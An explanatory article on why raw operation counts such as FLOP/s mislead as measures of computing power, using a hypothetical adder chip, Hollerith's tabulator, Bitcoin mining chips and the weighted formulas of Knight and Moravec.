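# Why operation counts mislead as measures of computing power, and how better measures handle unusual hardware

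## What a computing-power figure counts

A computing-power figure is a single number for how much calculation a machine can do, usually the number of arithmetic steps it can perform per second. Chip makers print these counts on data sheets, supercomputer rankings use them to order machines, and governments have written them into export rules. The count is easy to calculate and compare, but it ignores what the steps accomplish, so a cheap circuit that does nothing useful can score very well. How much this matters depends on what is counted.

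### Operations, instructions and number formats

An operation is one elementary step of arithmetic or logic, such as adding two numbers. An instruction is one command in a program, and the two do not match one to one. An instruction that fetches a number from memory does no arithmetic. On a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, one instruction can multiply dozens of pairs of numbers at once. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes instructions that multiply blocks of numbers, and multiplying two blocks of four rows by four columns takes 64 multiplications. Converting instructions per second, once the usual rating for a processor, into operations per second therefore requires knowing the machine.

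The two main kinds of numbers are integers, which are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. In a floating-point number, one bit (binary digit) holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent and the rest hold the leading digits. Bit width is the number of bits that store each number in an operation. The standard 64-bit floating-point format has 11 bits for the exponent and 52 for the digits. Some AMD chips support a 4-bit format with two bits for the exponent and one for the digits. This format can express only fifteen values, from −6 to 6, and the hardware extends their range by attaching a shared scale factor to each block of numbers.

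A FLOP is one floating-point operation of any bit width. This ambiguity did little harm for about forty years because, as Hawkins and Vuduc point out in *Back to Bits* (2025), people mostly took a FLOP to mean an addition or multiplication of 64-bit numbers, which was a fair proxy for the work in scientific computing. A 64-bit operation needs many more transistors and more energy than an 8-bit one, but each counts as one FLOP.

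Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. By convention, nearly every figure for AI hardware counts this step, called a multiply-accumulate (NVIDIA writes "multiply-add"), as two operations, although a modern chip does it with one instruction. In *A100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether the 312 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA lists for its A100 chip were multiply-accumulates or single operations. The answer was that the figure consists of 156 trillion additions and 156 trillion multiplications. A program that only adds can therefore reach at most half of such a figure.

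The same rule gives the number of operations in a job. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns produces M × N results, each of which takes K multiply-accumulates. NVIDIA counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so its total is 2 × M × N × K.

### A rate and a total

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a rate that describes hardware. FLOP, used as a total, is the amount of arithmetic in a job, regardless of which hardware does it or how long it takes. Sources don't spell the two consistently. NVIDIA's matrix formula above gives a total in "FLOPS", and AMD's product pages give rates in "PFLOPs".

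AMD launched its current top AI chip, the MI455X, in July 2026 and lists it at about 5 PFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers (a petaFLOP, PFLOP, is 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a teraFLOP, TFLOP, is 10¹²). Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds. One chip that ran at the listed rate for thirty days would do

$$5.03 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 2.592 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

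A thousand such chips would get through the same total in 43 minutes. Readers cannot tell from the total alone which of the two happened. The calculation is also correct only if the chip runs at the listed rate, which it never does for long.

### Where the listed rate comes from

Peak performance is the rate a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle. Engineers get it by multiplication:

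$$\text{peak} = \text{arithmetic units} \times \text{operations per unit per cycle} \times \text{cycles per second}.$$

For the MI455X, AMD lists 256 processing blocks and a top clock rate of 2,400 MHz, or 2.4 billion cycles per second. The missing factor appears in Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026), an analysis by a hardware publication: each block does up to 65,536 operations per cycle on 4-bit numbers. The product is

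$$256 \times 65{,}536 \times 2.4 \times 10^{9} \approx 4.03 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

or 40.3 PFLOP/s, the peak that AMD states. The multiply-accumulate convention is at work inside the middle factor. Chips and Cheese give 8,192 operations per cycle for each matrix unit and four matrix units per block, which makes only 32,768. The totals agree if the 8,192 are multiply-accumulates, each worth two.

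Nobody had to switch a chip on to get this number. AMD labels it "peak theoretical" and attributes it to calculations. It also holds for one number format only, and AMD's list for the same chip runs over a very wide range:

| Number format | Listed peak of the MI455X |
|---|---|
| 4-bit floating point | 40.3 PFLOP/s |
| 8-bit floating point | 20.1 PFLOP/s |
| 8-bit integer | 5 quadrillion integer operations per second |
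| 16-bit floating point, matrix units | 5 PFLOP/s |
| 16-bit floating point, other units | 0.315 PFLOP/s |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.315 PFLOP/s |
| 64-bit floating point | 0.005 PFLOP/s |

From top to bottom that is a factor of about 8,000. Bit width explains only part of it, since 8-bit integers run at a quarter of the rate of 8-bit floating-point numbers; the rest comes from AMD's choices about where to spend transistors. Those choices can reverse a ranking. The previous model, the MI355X, has a quarter of the MI455X's 4-bit peak, but AMD lists it at 78.6 TFLOP/s for 64-bit numbers, nearly sixteen times the newer chip's rate. Someone simulating the climate in 64-bit arithmetic and someone running a chatbot would disagree about which of the two is faster, and both would be right. (AMD also lists doubled rates for some formats, which count multiplications by zero that the hardware skips.)

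### Why real programs run slower

Sustained performance is the rate measured while a machine runs a real program. Its ratio to peak performance is the machine's utilization, which is always below one.

The clock accounts for some of the loss. A chip that works hard gets hot and draws more power than its limit allows, so it slows down. AMD warns in *System Speed-of-Light*, a manual page for its performance-measuring software, that some of its theoretical maxima assume the highest clock rate and may not be realistic for every workload. Companies also use different clocks to calculate the peak itself. In *Peak FLOPS*, Glenn Lockwood describes how they did this when submitting results for supercomputers built on NVIDIA's A100, whose top clock is 1,410 MHz. NVIDIA used to calculate the peak from about 1,305 MHz, a speed the chip could hold at its power limit, while the supercomputer maker HPE/Cray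 used the base clock of 1,095 MHz. The top clock gives a peak 29 percent higher than the base clock does for the same chip, and a lower stated peak also makes the measured result look more efficient.

A program may also have too little work to keep all of a GPU's units busy, which takes thousands of small tasks running at once. NVIDIA gives the example of a chip with eight processors and a job that splits into twelve equal blocks. The first eight blocks fill the chip, but the last four leave half of it idle, so average utilization is at most 75 percent.

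Memory usually costs far more than either. An adder can only add numbers that have reached it, and most numbers start out in memory chips beside the processor, which deliver a limited number of bytes per second. (A byte is eight bits.) If a chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, the slower activity sets the pace:

$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak rate}}\right).$$

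A presentation by AMD (2022) for Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the simple example of adding a constant to every number in a long list. With 32-bit numbers, the chip must read four bytes and write four back for each addition. The MI455X has very fast memory, which moves 23.3 trillion bytes per second, but that allows only 2.9 trillion of these additions per second. The chip's listed 32-bit peak is 315 trillion operations per second. This program can therefore use less than 1 percent of the advertised arithmetic, and extra adders would not speed it up.

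A program can get around the memory limit by using each number many times once it has been fetched. The MI455X's 16-bit peak divided by its memory bandwidth is about 216, so a program has to do about that many operations per byte fetched before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. NVIDIA gives the example of a neural-network layer that multiplies its inputs by a table of 1,024 × 4,096 weights. With 512 inputs processed together, the layer needs 4.3 billion operations and moves 13.6 million bytes, or 315 operations per byte, which is enough. With one input at a time, the chip still has to read the whole table but uses each weight only once, so it does about one operation per byte. That would keep the MI455X below half of one percent of its peak.

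Narrower number formats raise the number of operations per byte needed to keep the chip busy. In 4-bit numbers, the 512-input layer would move a quarter of the bytes and so reach about 1,260 operations per byte, but the chip needs more than 1,700 to reach its 4-bit peak. A layer that could keep the arithmetic units busy at 5 PFLOP/s would leave some of them idle at 40 PFLOP/s, at least if its data came from main memory. AMD writes that memory and data movement increasingly constrain AI work more than raw arithmetic does. Nick Ni, a product director at the company, describes the problem as "starving the engine" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Comparing Processors Is So Difficult*.

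### General-purpose and special-purpose hardware

A general-purpose processor reads its program from memory, so the same circuits can sort a list of names and then simulate a bridge. To do this, it needs transistors and energy to fetch and decode instructions and control what runs next. Special-purpose hardware is built for one or a few tasks and cannot run arbitrary programs, so its designers can leave out most of that circuitry and use the space for arithmetic. James Chuang of the chip-design software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that designs specialised for one field can improve performance per watt by orders of magnitude on the same manufacturing process.

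Most AI chips combine programmable and special-purpose circuits. The MI455X is programmable, but its matrix units do 16-bit arithmetic sixteen times faster than its more flexible units, and only work expressed as matrix multiplication runs at the higher rate. The chip also has four video decoders, which are special-purpose circuits in the strict sense. They do a great deal of arithmetic when they run, but AMD's FLOP/s figures don't include any of it.

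An operation count can miss useful work, and it does not measure flexibility. Two chips with the same peak get the same figure even if one can run any program and the other can run only one. Andy Heinig of the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS told Semiconductor Engineering that the industry needs a measure of how well a chip adapts to a change of application. Operations per second cannot be that measure, because a chip's peak is calculated without considering what its units can be programmed to do.

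### Who wants a single figure

Buyers want to know how fast a machine will run their own programs, and how much money and electricity that will take. They can use the peak figure to narrow their options at first, but it is a poor guide if their programs spend most of their time waiting for memory.

Historians of technology want to place a mechanical calculator, a vacuum-tube computer and a modern GPU on one curve. Many of the old machines had no floating-point circuits and no longer run, so historians often have to rely on documents that record little more than the time for one addition or one multiplication. AI forecasters care more about training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. They estimate this total and look for patterns in how it relates to its cost and to what the model can do.

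Export officials need a figure that they can calculate from a chip's design before it ships and that a manufacturer cannot easily dispute. Peak performance suits them despite its faults, and they have repeatedly changed how they correct it. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), US officials wrote that their previous formula could overstate the scientific capability of some systems by up to a factor of two, and arguably understated that of another class of supercomputer. They revised the criteria for advanced chips again in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

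AI regulators impose legal duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. No data sheet lists training compute, so the developer has to calculate it, either from the arithmetic in the model's design or from the number of chips, their peak rate, the running time and an estimate of utilization.

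## How a cheap circuit can outrank a supercomputer

If computing power means nothing more than operations per second, three premises lead to an odd result:

1. A machine's computing power is the number of operations it can do per second.
2. Every operation counts as one, whether it adds two single bits or multiplies two 64-bit numbers, and whether or not anyone has a use for the result.
3. One chip full of simple adders can do more operations per second than the world's fastest supercomputer.

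It follows that the chip is more powerful than the supercomputer. The argument is valid, so anyone who finds this absurd has to reject a premise. Someone could instead accept the conclusion and insist that "computing power" is just a name for this count. Nobody could refute that, but the count would then be of little interest to a buyer or an export official, who wants to know what a machine can do. Arithmetic can settle only the third premise.

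### The adder chip

A full adder is the basic circuit of binary addition. It handles one column of a sum: it takes two digits and a carry from the column to the right, and produces one digit of the answer and a new carry. The usual textbook design has about 28 transistors. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has about 80 billion transistors. A chip with the same number that consisted entirely of full adders would have room for

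$$\frac{80 \times 10^{9}}{28} \approx 2.86 \times 10^{9}\ \text{adders}.$$

At a clock rate of 1 GHz (a billion cycles per second, which is slow for a modern chip), each adder could do a billion one-bit additions per second, and the whole chip could do 2.86 × 10¹⁸.

LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, leads the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers. It reached 2.198 exaflop/s, or 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, with 13.8 million processor cores (TOP500, 2026). The adder chip's figure is 30 percent higher. The chip would be easy to design, since it is one small circuit copied 2.86 billion times, and once the design was paid for, manufacturing one chip might cost a few hundred dollars. Leading supercomputers cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

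So the third premise is true, at least on paper. The comparison is badly skewed, though. LineShine's figure is a sustained rate from a run in which it solved a huge system of equations, while the adder chip's is a peak. The operations also differ enormously in size. About half of LineShine's are multiplications of 64-bit floating-point numbers. The digits of such a number fill 53 bits (the 52 stored ones and a leading 1 that the format leaves out). In long multiplication, the product is the sum of 53 rows of 53 bits, and adding up the rows takes 52 × 53 = 2,756 one-bit additions. LineShine's multiplications alone are therefore worth

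$$1.1 \times 10^{18} \times 2{,}756 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{21}\ \text{one-bit additions per second},$$

about a thousand times what the adder chip can do. Real multipliers take shortcuts, so this is only a rough exchange rate, but it is far closer to the truth than one for one.

A more realistic version of the chip would use 32-bit adders, each with registers (small storage circuits) to hold the two inputs and the result. The 32 full adders in each 32-bit adder take 896 transistors, and the three 32-bit registers, at about 11 transistors per bit, bring the total to around 2,000. The chip has room for 40 million of these units, which together do 4 × 10¹⁶ additions per second at 1 GHz.

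Requiring wider numbers cuts the chip's figure by a factor of about 70, so it loses the lead. But 55 such chips would still slightly exceed LineShine, and a single one has 127 times the listed 32-bit floating-point peak of AMD's MI455X. The requirement therefore makes the trick more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

### Power and memory

A chip with this much arithmetic might melt, in which case it would not outrank the supercomputer. In 2014, Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published a table of the energy that basic operations need, which chip designers still cite. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), a talk about Google's AI chips, repeats his figure of 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for adding two 8-bit numbers on a chip made with the 45-nanometre process. *Functions to compute energy per operation on a chip* (V0XNIHILI), a short program based on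 the same table, uses 0.1 picojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers. Both figures work out to between 0.003 and 0.004 picojoules per bit.

The 45-nanometre process is old, and the energy an adder uses fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.3 between it and the 7-nanometre process, according to kevins981 (2021) in *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, a set of notes on a paper by Google's engineers. On the newer process, the one-bit chip would use roughly 2 to 4.5 kilowatts for its additions. Transistors also leak current when they are idle. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives a figure equivalent to about 10 billionths of a watt per transistor, so 80 billion transistors would leak around 800 watts.

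The energy needed for additions doesn't rule out the adder chip. Cooling several kilowatts on one chip is hard, but ten chips running at 100 MHz would do the same number of additions with only about a kilowatt of heat in each. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), which is thousands of times more than all ten chips together.

The trouble starts when the chip has to add numbers that somebody cares about. Each 32-bit addition needs two inputs of four bytes each and produces a four-byte result, so it moves 12 bytes. To keep all 40 million adders busy, memory would have to supply and accept

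$$4 \times 10^{16} \times 12 = 4.8 \times 10^{17}\ \text{bytes per second}.$$

The MI455X's memory moves 2.33 × 10¹³ bytes per second, about 1/20,600 of what the adder chip needs. The H100's memory moves about 3.35 × 10¹², or 1/143,000 of what it needs. Even with the MI455X's memory, the adder chip would sustain only 1.9 trillion additions per second, a utilization of 0.005 percent, and LineShine would be more than a million times faster. About 1,940 adders would be enough to keep up with that memory, so removing the other 39,998,000 would not slow the chip down.

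Faster memory would not be a practical solution because moving data takes so much energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates that reading main memory takes about 5 picojoules per bit. Moving the 96 bits for one addition would then take 480 picojoules, at least 4,800 times as much as the addition itself. Moving data for the whole chip would take 19 megawatts, nearly half of what LineShine draws.

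Reusing data saves this energy as well as time, and some chips have the reuse built into their layout. Google's TPU, an AI chip, has 65,536 arithmetic units in a 256-by-256 grid, and numbers move from one unit to its neighbour instead of going back to memory. According to Jouppi, each fetched number is used more than 100 times, and the energy overhead per calculation falls to less than a tenth. A chip that consists mostly of arithmetic units is therefore a reasonable design as long as its work is matrix multiplication. Unrelated sums allow no such reuse, however the adders are arranged.

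### What the count leaves out

An operation count therefore omits the width and kind of each operation, the delivery of data, the ability to run other programs, and the value of the result. The arithmetic above covered width and data. The last two are harder to quantify.

The adder chip cannot read instructions, or compare two numbers and choose what to do next. It cannot even multiply by repeated addition, because no circuit passes a sum from one adder to the next or decides when to stop. The circuits for these abilities don't raise a processor's count of arithmetic operations. Jouppi points out that in ordinary processors, control circuits, registers and on-chip memory use more energy than the arithmetic does. A designer who wanted the highest operation count for the money would remove these parts first.

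Measuring sustained performance does not solve the problem, even though the chip sustains so little when it has to fetch its data. If a small change to the wiring gives each 32-bit adder its own last result as one input and the number 1 as the other, the chip needs no memory traffic and every adder works on every cycle. The chip then sustains its peak of 4 × 10¹⁶ additions per second. After one second, all 40 million registers hold the number one billion, a result anyone could have predicted without running the chip.

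The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a similar early example in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He imagined a machine whose display flashes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on at fixed intervals. An adult can predict what comes next and so learns nothing from it, though a young child might learn something. Moravec proposed a measure of computing power on which a completely predictable machine scores zero.

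A related objection comes from economics, where a price index has to follow a fixed basket of goods, or a change in the index may only mean that the basket has changed. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) objected that the old rating in millions of instructions per second has no fixed basket, since it counts a division the same as an addition. He compared using this rating to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed, fuel economy and safety. The comparison fits the adder chip well, since an engine revs most freely when it is disconnected from the wheels.

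### Hollerith's census tabulator

Nobody would buy the adder chip, but people have built useful machines that were nearly as limited. In the late 1880s Herman Hollerith designed an electrical tabulator, which the US government used for the 1890 census. Clerks punched the census data into cards with 288 possible hole positions. An operator then pressed a grid of metal pins onto one card at a time. Where a pin went through a hole, it closed an electrical circuit, and certain circuits advanced a mechanical counter by one.

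The tabulator could not subtract, multiply or divide, and it could add only in the sense that it could count. Nordhaus reports that it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours in a government test in 1889, or 0.53 cards per second.

How many operations that is depends on what counts as one. If each card is one operation, the tabulator did about one every two seconds, and a schoolchild can add single digits faster than that. If checking each of the 288 positions for a hole is a one-bit operation, the rate is 153 per second. Both rates understate how useful the tabulator was, whereas the operation count overstates the usefulness of the adder chip. The government wanted the tabulator because it counted people by category much faster than any other method available.

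The test figure is at least a sustained rate on real work. Like the adder chip's rate, it was probably limited by how fast data could be fed in. Someone had to place each card, press the pins down and remove the card, which takes about two seconds, so faster counters would not have helped much.

Nordhaus likens the tabulator to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion but could not have played tic-tac-toe. Astronomers use similarly specialized Japanese machines, the GRAPE series, to calculate the gravitational pull between stars. Each of these machines could do only one job, but that job was important enough to justify building it.

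### Bitcoin mining chips

The largest collection of such machines today mines Bitcoin, a digital currency that rewards computers for winning a guessing race. Each computer, called a miner, combines a summary of recent transactions with a number it can vary, then runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into an essentially random number called a hash. The miner wins if the hash falls below a target. The only known way to find such a hash is to keep guessing, so companies make chips that only compute Bitcoin hashes.

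Nobody counts the guesses directly. Analysts infer them from how often someone wins. Bitcoin's software sets a difficulty, and on average a win takes 2³² (about 4.3 billion) guesses multiplied by that difficulty. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 134.82 trillion for 14 to 27 November 2026 and an average of 558 seconds between wins. The network's rate was therefore

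$$\frac{134.82 \times 10^{12} \times 2^{32}}{558\ \text{s}} \approx 1.04 \times 10^{21}\ \text{hashes per second},$$

which matches the 1,038 quintillion per second that the site reports.

Each Bitcoin hash takes two runs of the core of SHA-256, as the blogger mrb notes, and each run repeats a scrambling step 64 times on eight 32-bit numbers. *Bitcoin mining on an Apollo Guidance Computer* (2019) describes the step. In the published definition of SHA-256, it consists of 7 additions, 13 logical operations such as AND and XOR, and 6 rotations, which move the bits of a number around in a circle. For 48 of the 64 steps, the chip also has to prepare a fresh input, with 3 more additions, 4 logical operations and 6 rotations or shifts. Eight additions finish the run. The total depends on which of these count as operations:

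| What counts as an operation | Operations per Bitcoin hash | Network total per second |
|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Additions and logic | 3,248 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Additions, logic, rotations and shifts | 4,592 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

It makes sense to leave out the rotations because, although a general-purpose processor needs an instruction for each one, a mining chip does them with wiring alone and needs no transistors. The middle row is probably the fairest. On that count, the Bitcoin network does about 1.5 million times as many operations per second as LineShine. The true totals are slightly lower because mining chips skip a few steps whose results don't change between guesses.

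Unlike the adder chip's figure, this is a sustained rate. A mining chip needs hardly any data, because it receives 80 bytes and repeatedly changes one number in them. Its operations are also 32 bits wide, and no one can predict their results. Mining chips avoid most of the adder chip's problems, but comparing them with LineShine is still nearly useless, because mining is the only program they can run.

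This limit doesn't apply to general-purpose computers, which can also mine Bitcoin. *Bitcoin mining on an Apollo Guidance Computer* describes how a computer of the type that steered spacecraft to the Moon in the 1960s can do so, at 10.3 seconds per hash. No mining chip could steer a spacecraft. LineShine would lose badly to a warehouse of mining chips at hashing, which is the only task on which they can be fairly compared because the chips can't do anything else.

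In late November, the Bitcoin network made about 5.8 × 10²³ guesses for every winning one, and miners threw the rest away. Hardly any computation has ever been more wasteful by that standard, but the guessing still has value. A winner receives 3.125 new bitcoins, worth about $187,000 at the price on 27 November, and the cost of guessing makes Bitcoin's records expensive to tamper with. If Bitcoin's users agreed to switch to a different function, the same chips could still do as many operations per second, but they would be scrap. A measure based only on the circuit could not reflect that loss of value, because the circuit would be unchanged.

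In May 2013 several news outlets reported that the Bitcoin network had overtaken the world's supercomputers. CNNMoney's *How big is Bitcoin?* (2013) put the network at more than 1,000 petaflops, against less than 18 for Titan, then the fastest supercomputer. Quartz's *The bitcoin network is now more powerful than the top 500 supercomputers* described it as eight times as powerful as the TOP500 supercomputers combined and called it the world's first exascale computer (one that reaches 10¹⁸ FLOP/s).

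A Bitcoin hash contains no floating-point operations, so these figures depended entirely on a conversion rate. The Kurzweil Library's *Bitcoin network speed 8 times faster than top 500 supercomputers combined* (2013) gives the rate as 12,700 FLOP per hash, which is more than twice the number of operations of any kind that a hash requires. The rate was an estimate of how many floating-point operations a graphics card could have done in the time it took to compute one hash.

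The conversion made some sense while miners used graphics cards, because a card's owner could have lent it to a scientific project instead, and the conversion estimated the computing power such projects were missing. Even then, the conversion rate depended on the brand, because AMD's cards were better at hashing than NVIDIA's, relative to their floating-point speed. The supercomputer total was also weak. The Kurzweil Library pointed out that it was based on data from 2011, with no indication of whether it counted peak or sustained rates.

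Converting hashes to FLOP stopped being meaningful once miners moved to special-purpose chips, and CNNMoney was already reporting that professionals with custom-built machines dominated mining. A chip without floating-point circuits gives up no floating-point work when it mines, so its correct conversion rate is zero. At 12,700 FLOP per hash, today's network would be rated at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, as much as six million LineShines, even though its chips can't do floating-point arithmetic.

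## Formulas that weight operations, word length and memory

The adder chip scores well because a plain count treats its only operation as representative of everything a computer does. One solution is to choose a mix of operations in advance, time each of them, and give credit for more memory and for longer words, the groups of bits that a machine handles as one number. US export officials used a formula of this kind, called Composite Theoretical Performance, for years. Two older formulas, by Kenneth Knight and Hans Moravec, matter more for comparing machines from different eras.

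### Knight's index

Knight (1966), in *Changes in Computer Performance*, rated 225 general-purpose computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. To find out how often programs use each kind of operation, he examined about 15 million operations from more than 100 scientific problems on two IBM machines, the 704 and the 7090. For commercial work he examined over a million operations from nine programs on an IBM 705, including payroll, billing and inventory control. His scientific mix was:

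| Kind of operation | Share of the mix |
|---|---|
| Fixed-point additions, subtractions and comparisons | 10% |
| Floating-point additions and subtractions | 10% |
| Multiplications | 6% |
| Divisions | 2% |
| Branches, shifts, logic and loading registers | 72% |

Almost three quarters of the work was therefore not ordinary arithmetic. In the commercial mix, the last group had 74 percent, and floating-point addition and division had none.

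Knight multiplied each share by the time a machine takes for that operation, which gave the time for a million typical operations, $t_c$. He added the time the processor would stand idle during those operations, waiting for input and output, $t_{I/O}$. Both are in microseconds. The full index is

$$P = \frac{10^{12}}{t_c + t_{I/O}} \times \left[\frac{(L-7) \times T \times W}{32{,}000 \times (36-7)}\right]^{i},$$

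where $L$ is the word length in bits, $T$ is the number of words in memory, and $W$ doubles the credit for machines whose words vary in length. The bracket equals 1 for a machine with 32,000 fixed words of 36 bits. The exponent $i$ is one half for scientific work and one third for commercial work.

Knight based the operation shares on measurements, but found no workable way to measure how memory affects performance. He therefore surveyed 43 engineers, programmers and other knowledgeable people, and set the memory credit by fitting its exponent to their answers.

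That exponent has a large effect on the score. ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1946, could do 5,000 additions per second but could store only about 20 numbers. The bracketed term alone cuts its scientific score to 2.4 percent of what it would otherwise be, and its commercial score to 8 percent. Knight's final figures were 7.4 scientific and 44.7 commercial operations per second.

The choice of mix can also reverse a ranking. Whirlwind, an early computer with short words, scored 110.7 for scientific work, slightly above SEAC, another computer, at 102.8. For commercial work, SEAC scored 253.8 and Whirlwind only 45.6.

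In 2002 Nordhaus printed a shortened version of Knight's index that put the square root over the whole fraction, so a machine twice as fast would score only 41 percent higher. In Knight's formula the exponent applies only to the bracketed memory term, so doubling the speed doubles the score.

The adder chip with one-bit adders has no score, because the formula takes the square root of $L-7$, which is negative. The version with 32-bit adders scores zero because it cannot branch, shift or load a register on command, so 72 percent of the mix would take infinitely long.

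The input-output term would also lower the chip's score. Knight assumed that a scientific program on a machine with magnetic tape reads 20,000 words and writes 20,000 for every million operations. Even if the chip had the MI455X's memory in place of tape, that traffic would limit it to about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, less than half a percent of its peak.

This improves on a plain count, though a designer could still get around it. Knight's formula needs only a time for each operation, so a chip with separate banks of adders, multipliers and logic circuits could score well even if no program could connect them. If all 120 million of its registers counted as memory, the bracket would also multiply the scientific score by 57.

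Knight avoided the problem by leaving special-purpose computers off his list, because their limited arithmetic or input-output equipment did not fit the formula. That was sensible, but his index therefore does not cover a machine like Hollerith's tabulator.

### Moravec's formula

Moravec's formula needs far less data. He derived it from a measure of how much information a machine produces as it moves from one state to the next. As Nordhaus gives it, the result is

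$$\text{power} = 0.05 \times \frac{6 + \log_2(\text{memory}) + \text{word length}}{(7 \times \text{add time} + \text{multiply time})/8}.$$

The denominator is the average time per operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator is the number of bits credited to each operation. The logarithm of memory is the number of bits needed to specify one memory location, and the 6 is a fixed allowance. The factor of 0.05 scales the result to align with modern benchmark ratings.

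Averaging times rather than speeds matters here. If a machine multiplies a thousand times more slowly than it adds, its average operation takes 126 times as long as an addition, and speeding up the additions barely reduces that average.

Nordhaus calls the result units of computer power, or UCP, and describes one unit as the ability to add twenty 32-bit numbers in a second. His worked example is a machine that does 20 million additions per second with 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory, and multiplies five times more slowly than it adds. An addition takes 0.05 microseconds and a multiplication 0.25, so the average is

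$$\frac{7 \times 0.05 + 0.25}{8} = 0.075\ \text{microseconds}.$$

The credit is 6 + 9.3 + 32 = 47.3 bits, and the formula gives

$$0.05 \times \frac{47.3}{7.5 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 31.5\ \text{million}.$$

Nordhaus (2002) rates his example machine at one million, but his printed formula gives about 32 times as much. He may have left out a division by 32, the standard word length, which would bring the result to 0.99 million. His later paper, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), doesn't confirm this. It counts only half of the word length, drops the factor of 0.05 and gives no worked example. A similar discrepancy appears in a 2001 draft, which has no factor of 0.05 and gives the example machine one million additions per second. The result should be 31.5 million, but the draft also states one million.

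The 2002 appendix is better evidence, because it lists both the data for each machine and the score Nordhaus assigned:

| Machine | Word length (bits) | Printed formula (UCP) | Divided by 32 | Nordhaus's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Mark I | 40 | 1,026 | 32 | 1,030 |
| EDSAC | 36 | 1,486 | 46 | 1,540 |
| IBM 604 | 16.6 | 666 | 21 | 932 |

Nordhaus probably rated real machines by replacing the 6 in the printed formula with 26 and halving the word length, since these changes reproduce all three entries. He clearly did not divide by 32, and he doesn't seem to have used the formula as printed, which gives a value well below his entry for the IBM 604.

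On that version the example machine would score 34 million, so the mistake is most likely in the example, and the description of the unit as twenty additions per second is too high for the same table. For some early calculators, Nordhaus divided additions per second by 1.77. This doesn't affect ratios between machines in the table, but anyone who rates a new machine by the description and compares it with the table will be off by a factor of ten or more.

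### The adder chip in Moravec's formula

The adder chip has no multiplier, so its multiplication time is infinite and its score is zero. Most early calculators couldn't multiply either, but Nordhaus avoided giving them zero by assuming that their operators multiplied by repeated addition, and that a machine which only counts upwards has a memory of one word. In his table, multiplication on the Burroughs Model 9, an adding machine of 1905, takes as long as 15 additions.

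The adder chip cannot organise repeated additions by itself, but a person with a Burroughs machine had to do the organising too. Suppose a small external controller does it for the chip, by the method of long multiplication. One 32-bit multiplication then takes about 32 additions, and the average operation takes (7 + 32)/8 = 4.9 times as long as an addition. If the chip multiplied as fast as it adds, its score would be only 4.9 times higher. At 4 × 10¹⁶ additions per second and one word of memory, the chip scores

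$$0.05 \times \frac{6 + 5 + 32}{4.875 \times 2.5 \times 10^{-17}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{16}\ \text{UCP}.$$

The fastest personal computer in Nordhaus's 2002 table scores 2.76 × 10⁹ UCP. For supercomputers he used a rough rate of 2.5 UCP per FLOP/s, which would give LineShine a score of 5.5 × 10¹⁸ UCP. About 310 adder chips would match it, compared with 55 on a plain count of operations. The formula makes matching LineShine this way about six times as expensive, but that does little to prevent it when each chip costs a few hundred dollars.

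This calculation treats "add time" as one second divided by the number of additions the chip does in that second. If add time instead means the delay of a single adder, one nanosecond, the chip scores only 4.4 × 10⁸, about a sixth of that personal computer's score. But then LineShine's 13.8 million cores wouldn't raise its score either. Moravec's formula suits machines that do one thing at a time, and it doesn't distinguish 40 million adders working on one problem from 40 million unrelated adders.

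Including memory doesn't fix the formula, because memory enters only as a logarithm. If the machine in Nordhaus's example had a terabyte of memory instead of 640 bits, more than twelve billion times as much, its score would rise by 71 percent. Its score on Knight's scientific index would rise by a factor of more than 100,000. The two formulas can't both be right, and neither could be checked against machines of that size when it was devised.

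An adder chip that adds 1 to its last result scores as well as one that adds useful numbers, because the formula counts a full word of information for every operation, however predictable the answer.

Nordhaus's formula similarly overrates Hollerith's tabulator, a machine that people did use. He treated the whole punched card as one 288-bit word. The printed formula therefore credits each operation with 302 bits, seven times what a 32-bit machine with one word of memory would get, although the counters only ever added one. His final ratings were 0.35 UCP for the tabulator and 0.037 for a person with a pencil. That factor of ten may be reasonable for counting people in a census, but the person would do better at almost any other job. A Bitcoin mining chip has the opposite problem. It scores zero, however much it earns, because it cannot multiply and nobody can choose the numbers it adds.

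### The case against MIPS

For all their faults, both formulas at least hold the mix of operations constant. MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, usually does not. Nordhaus defines it as

$$\text{MIPS} = \frac{\text{clock rate}}{\text{cycles per instruction} \times 10^6}.$$

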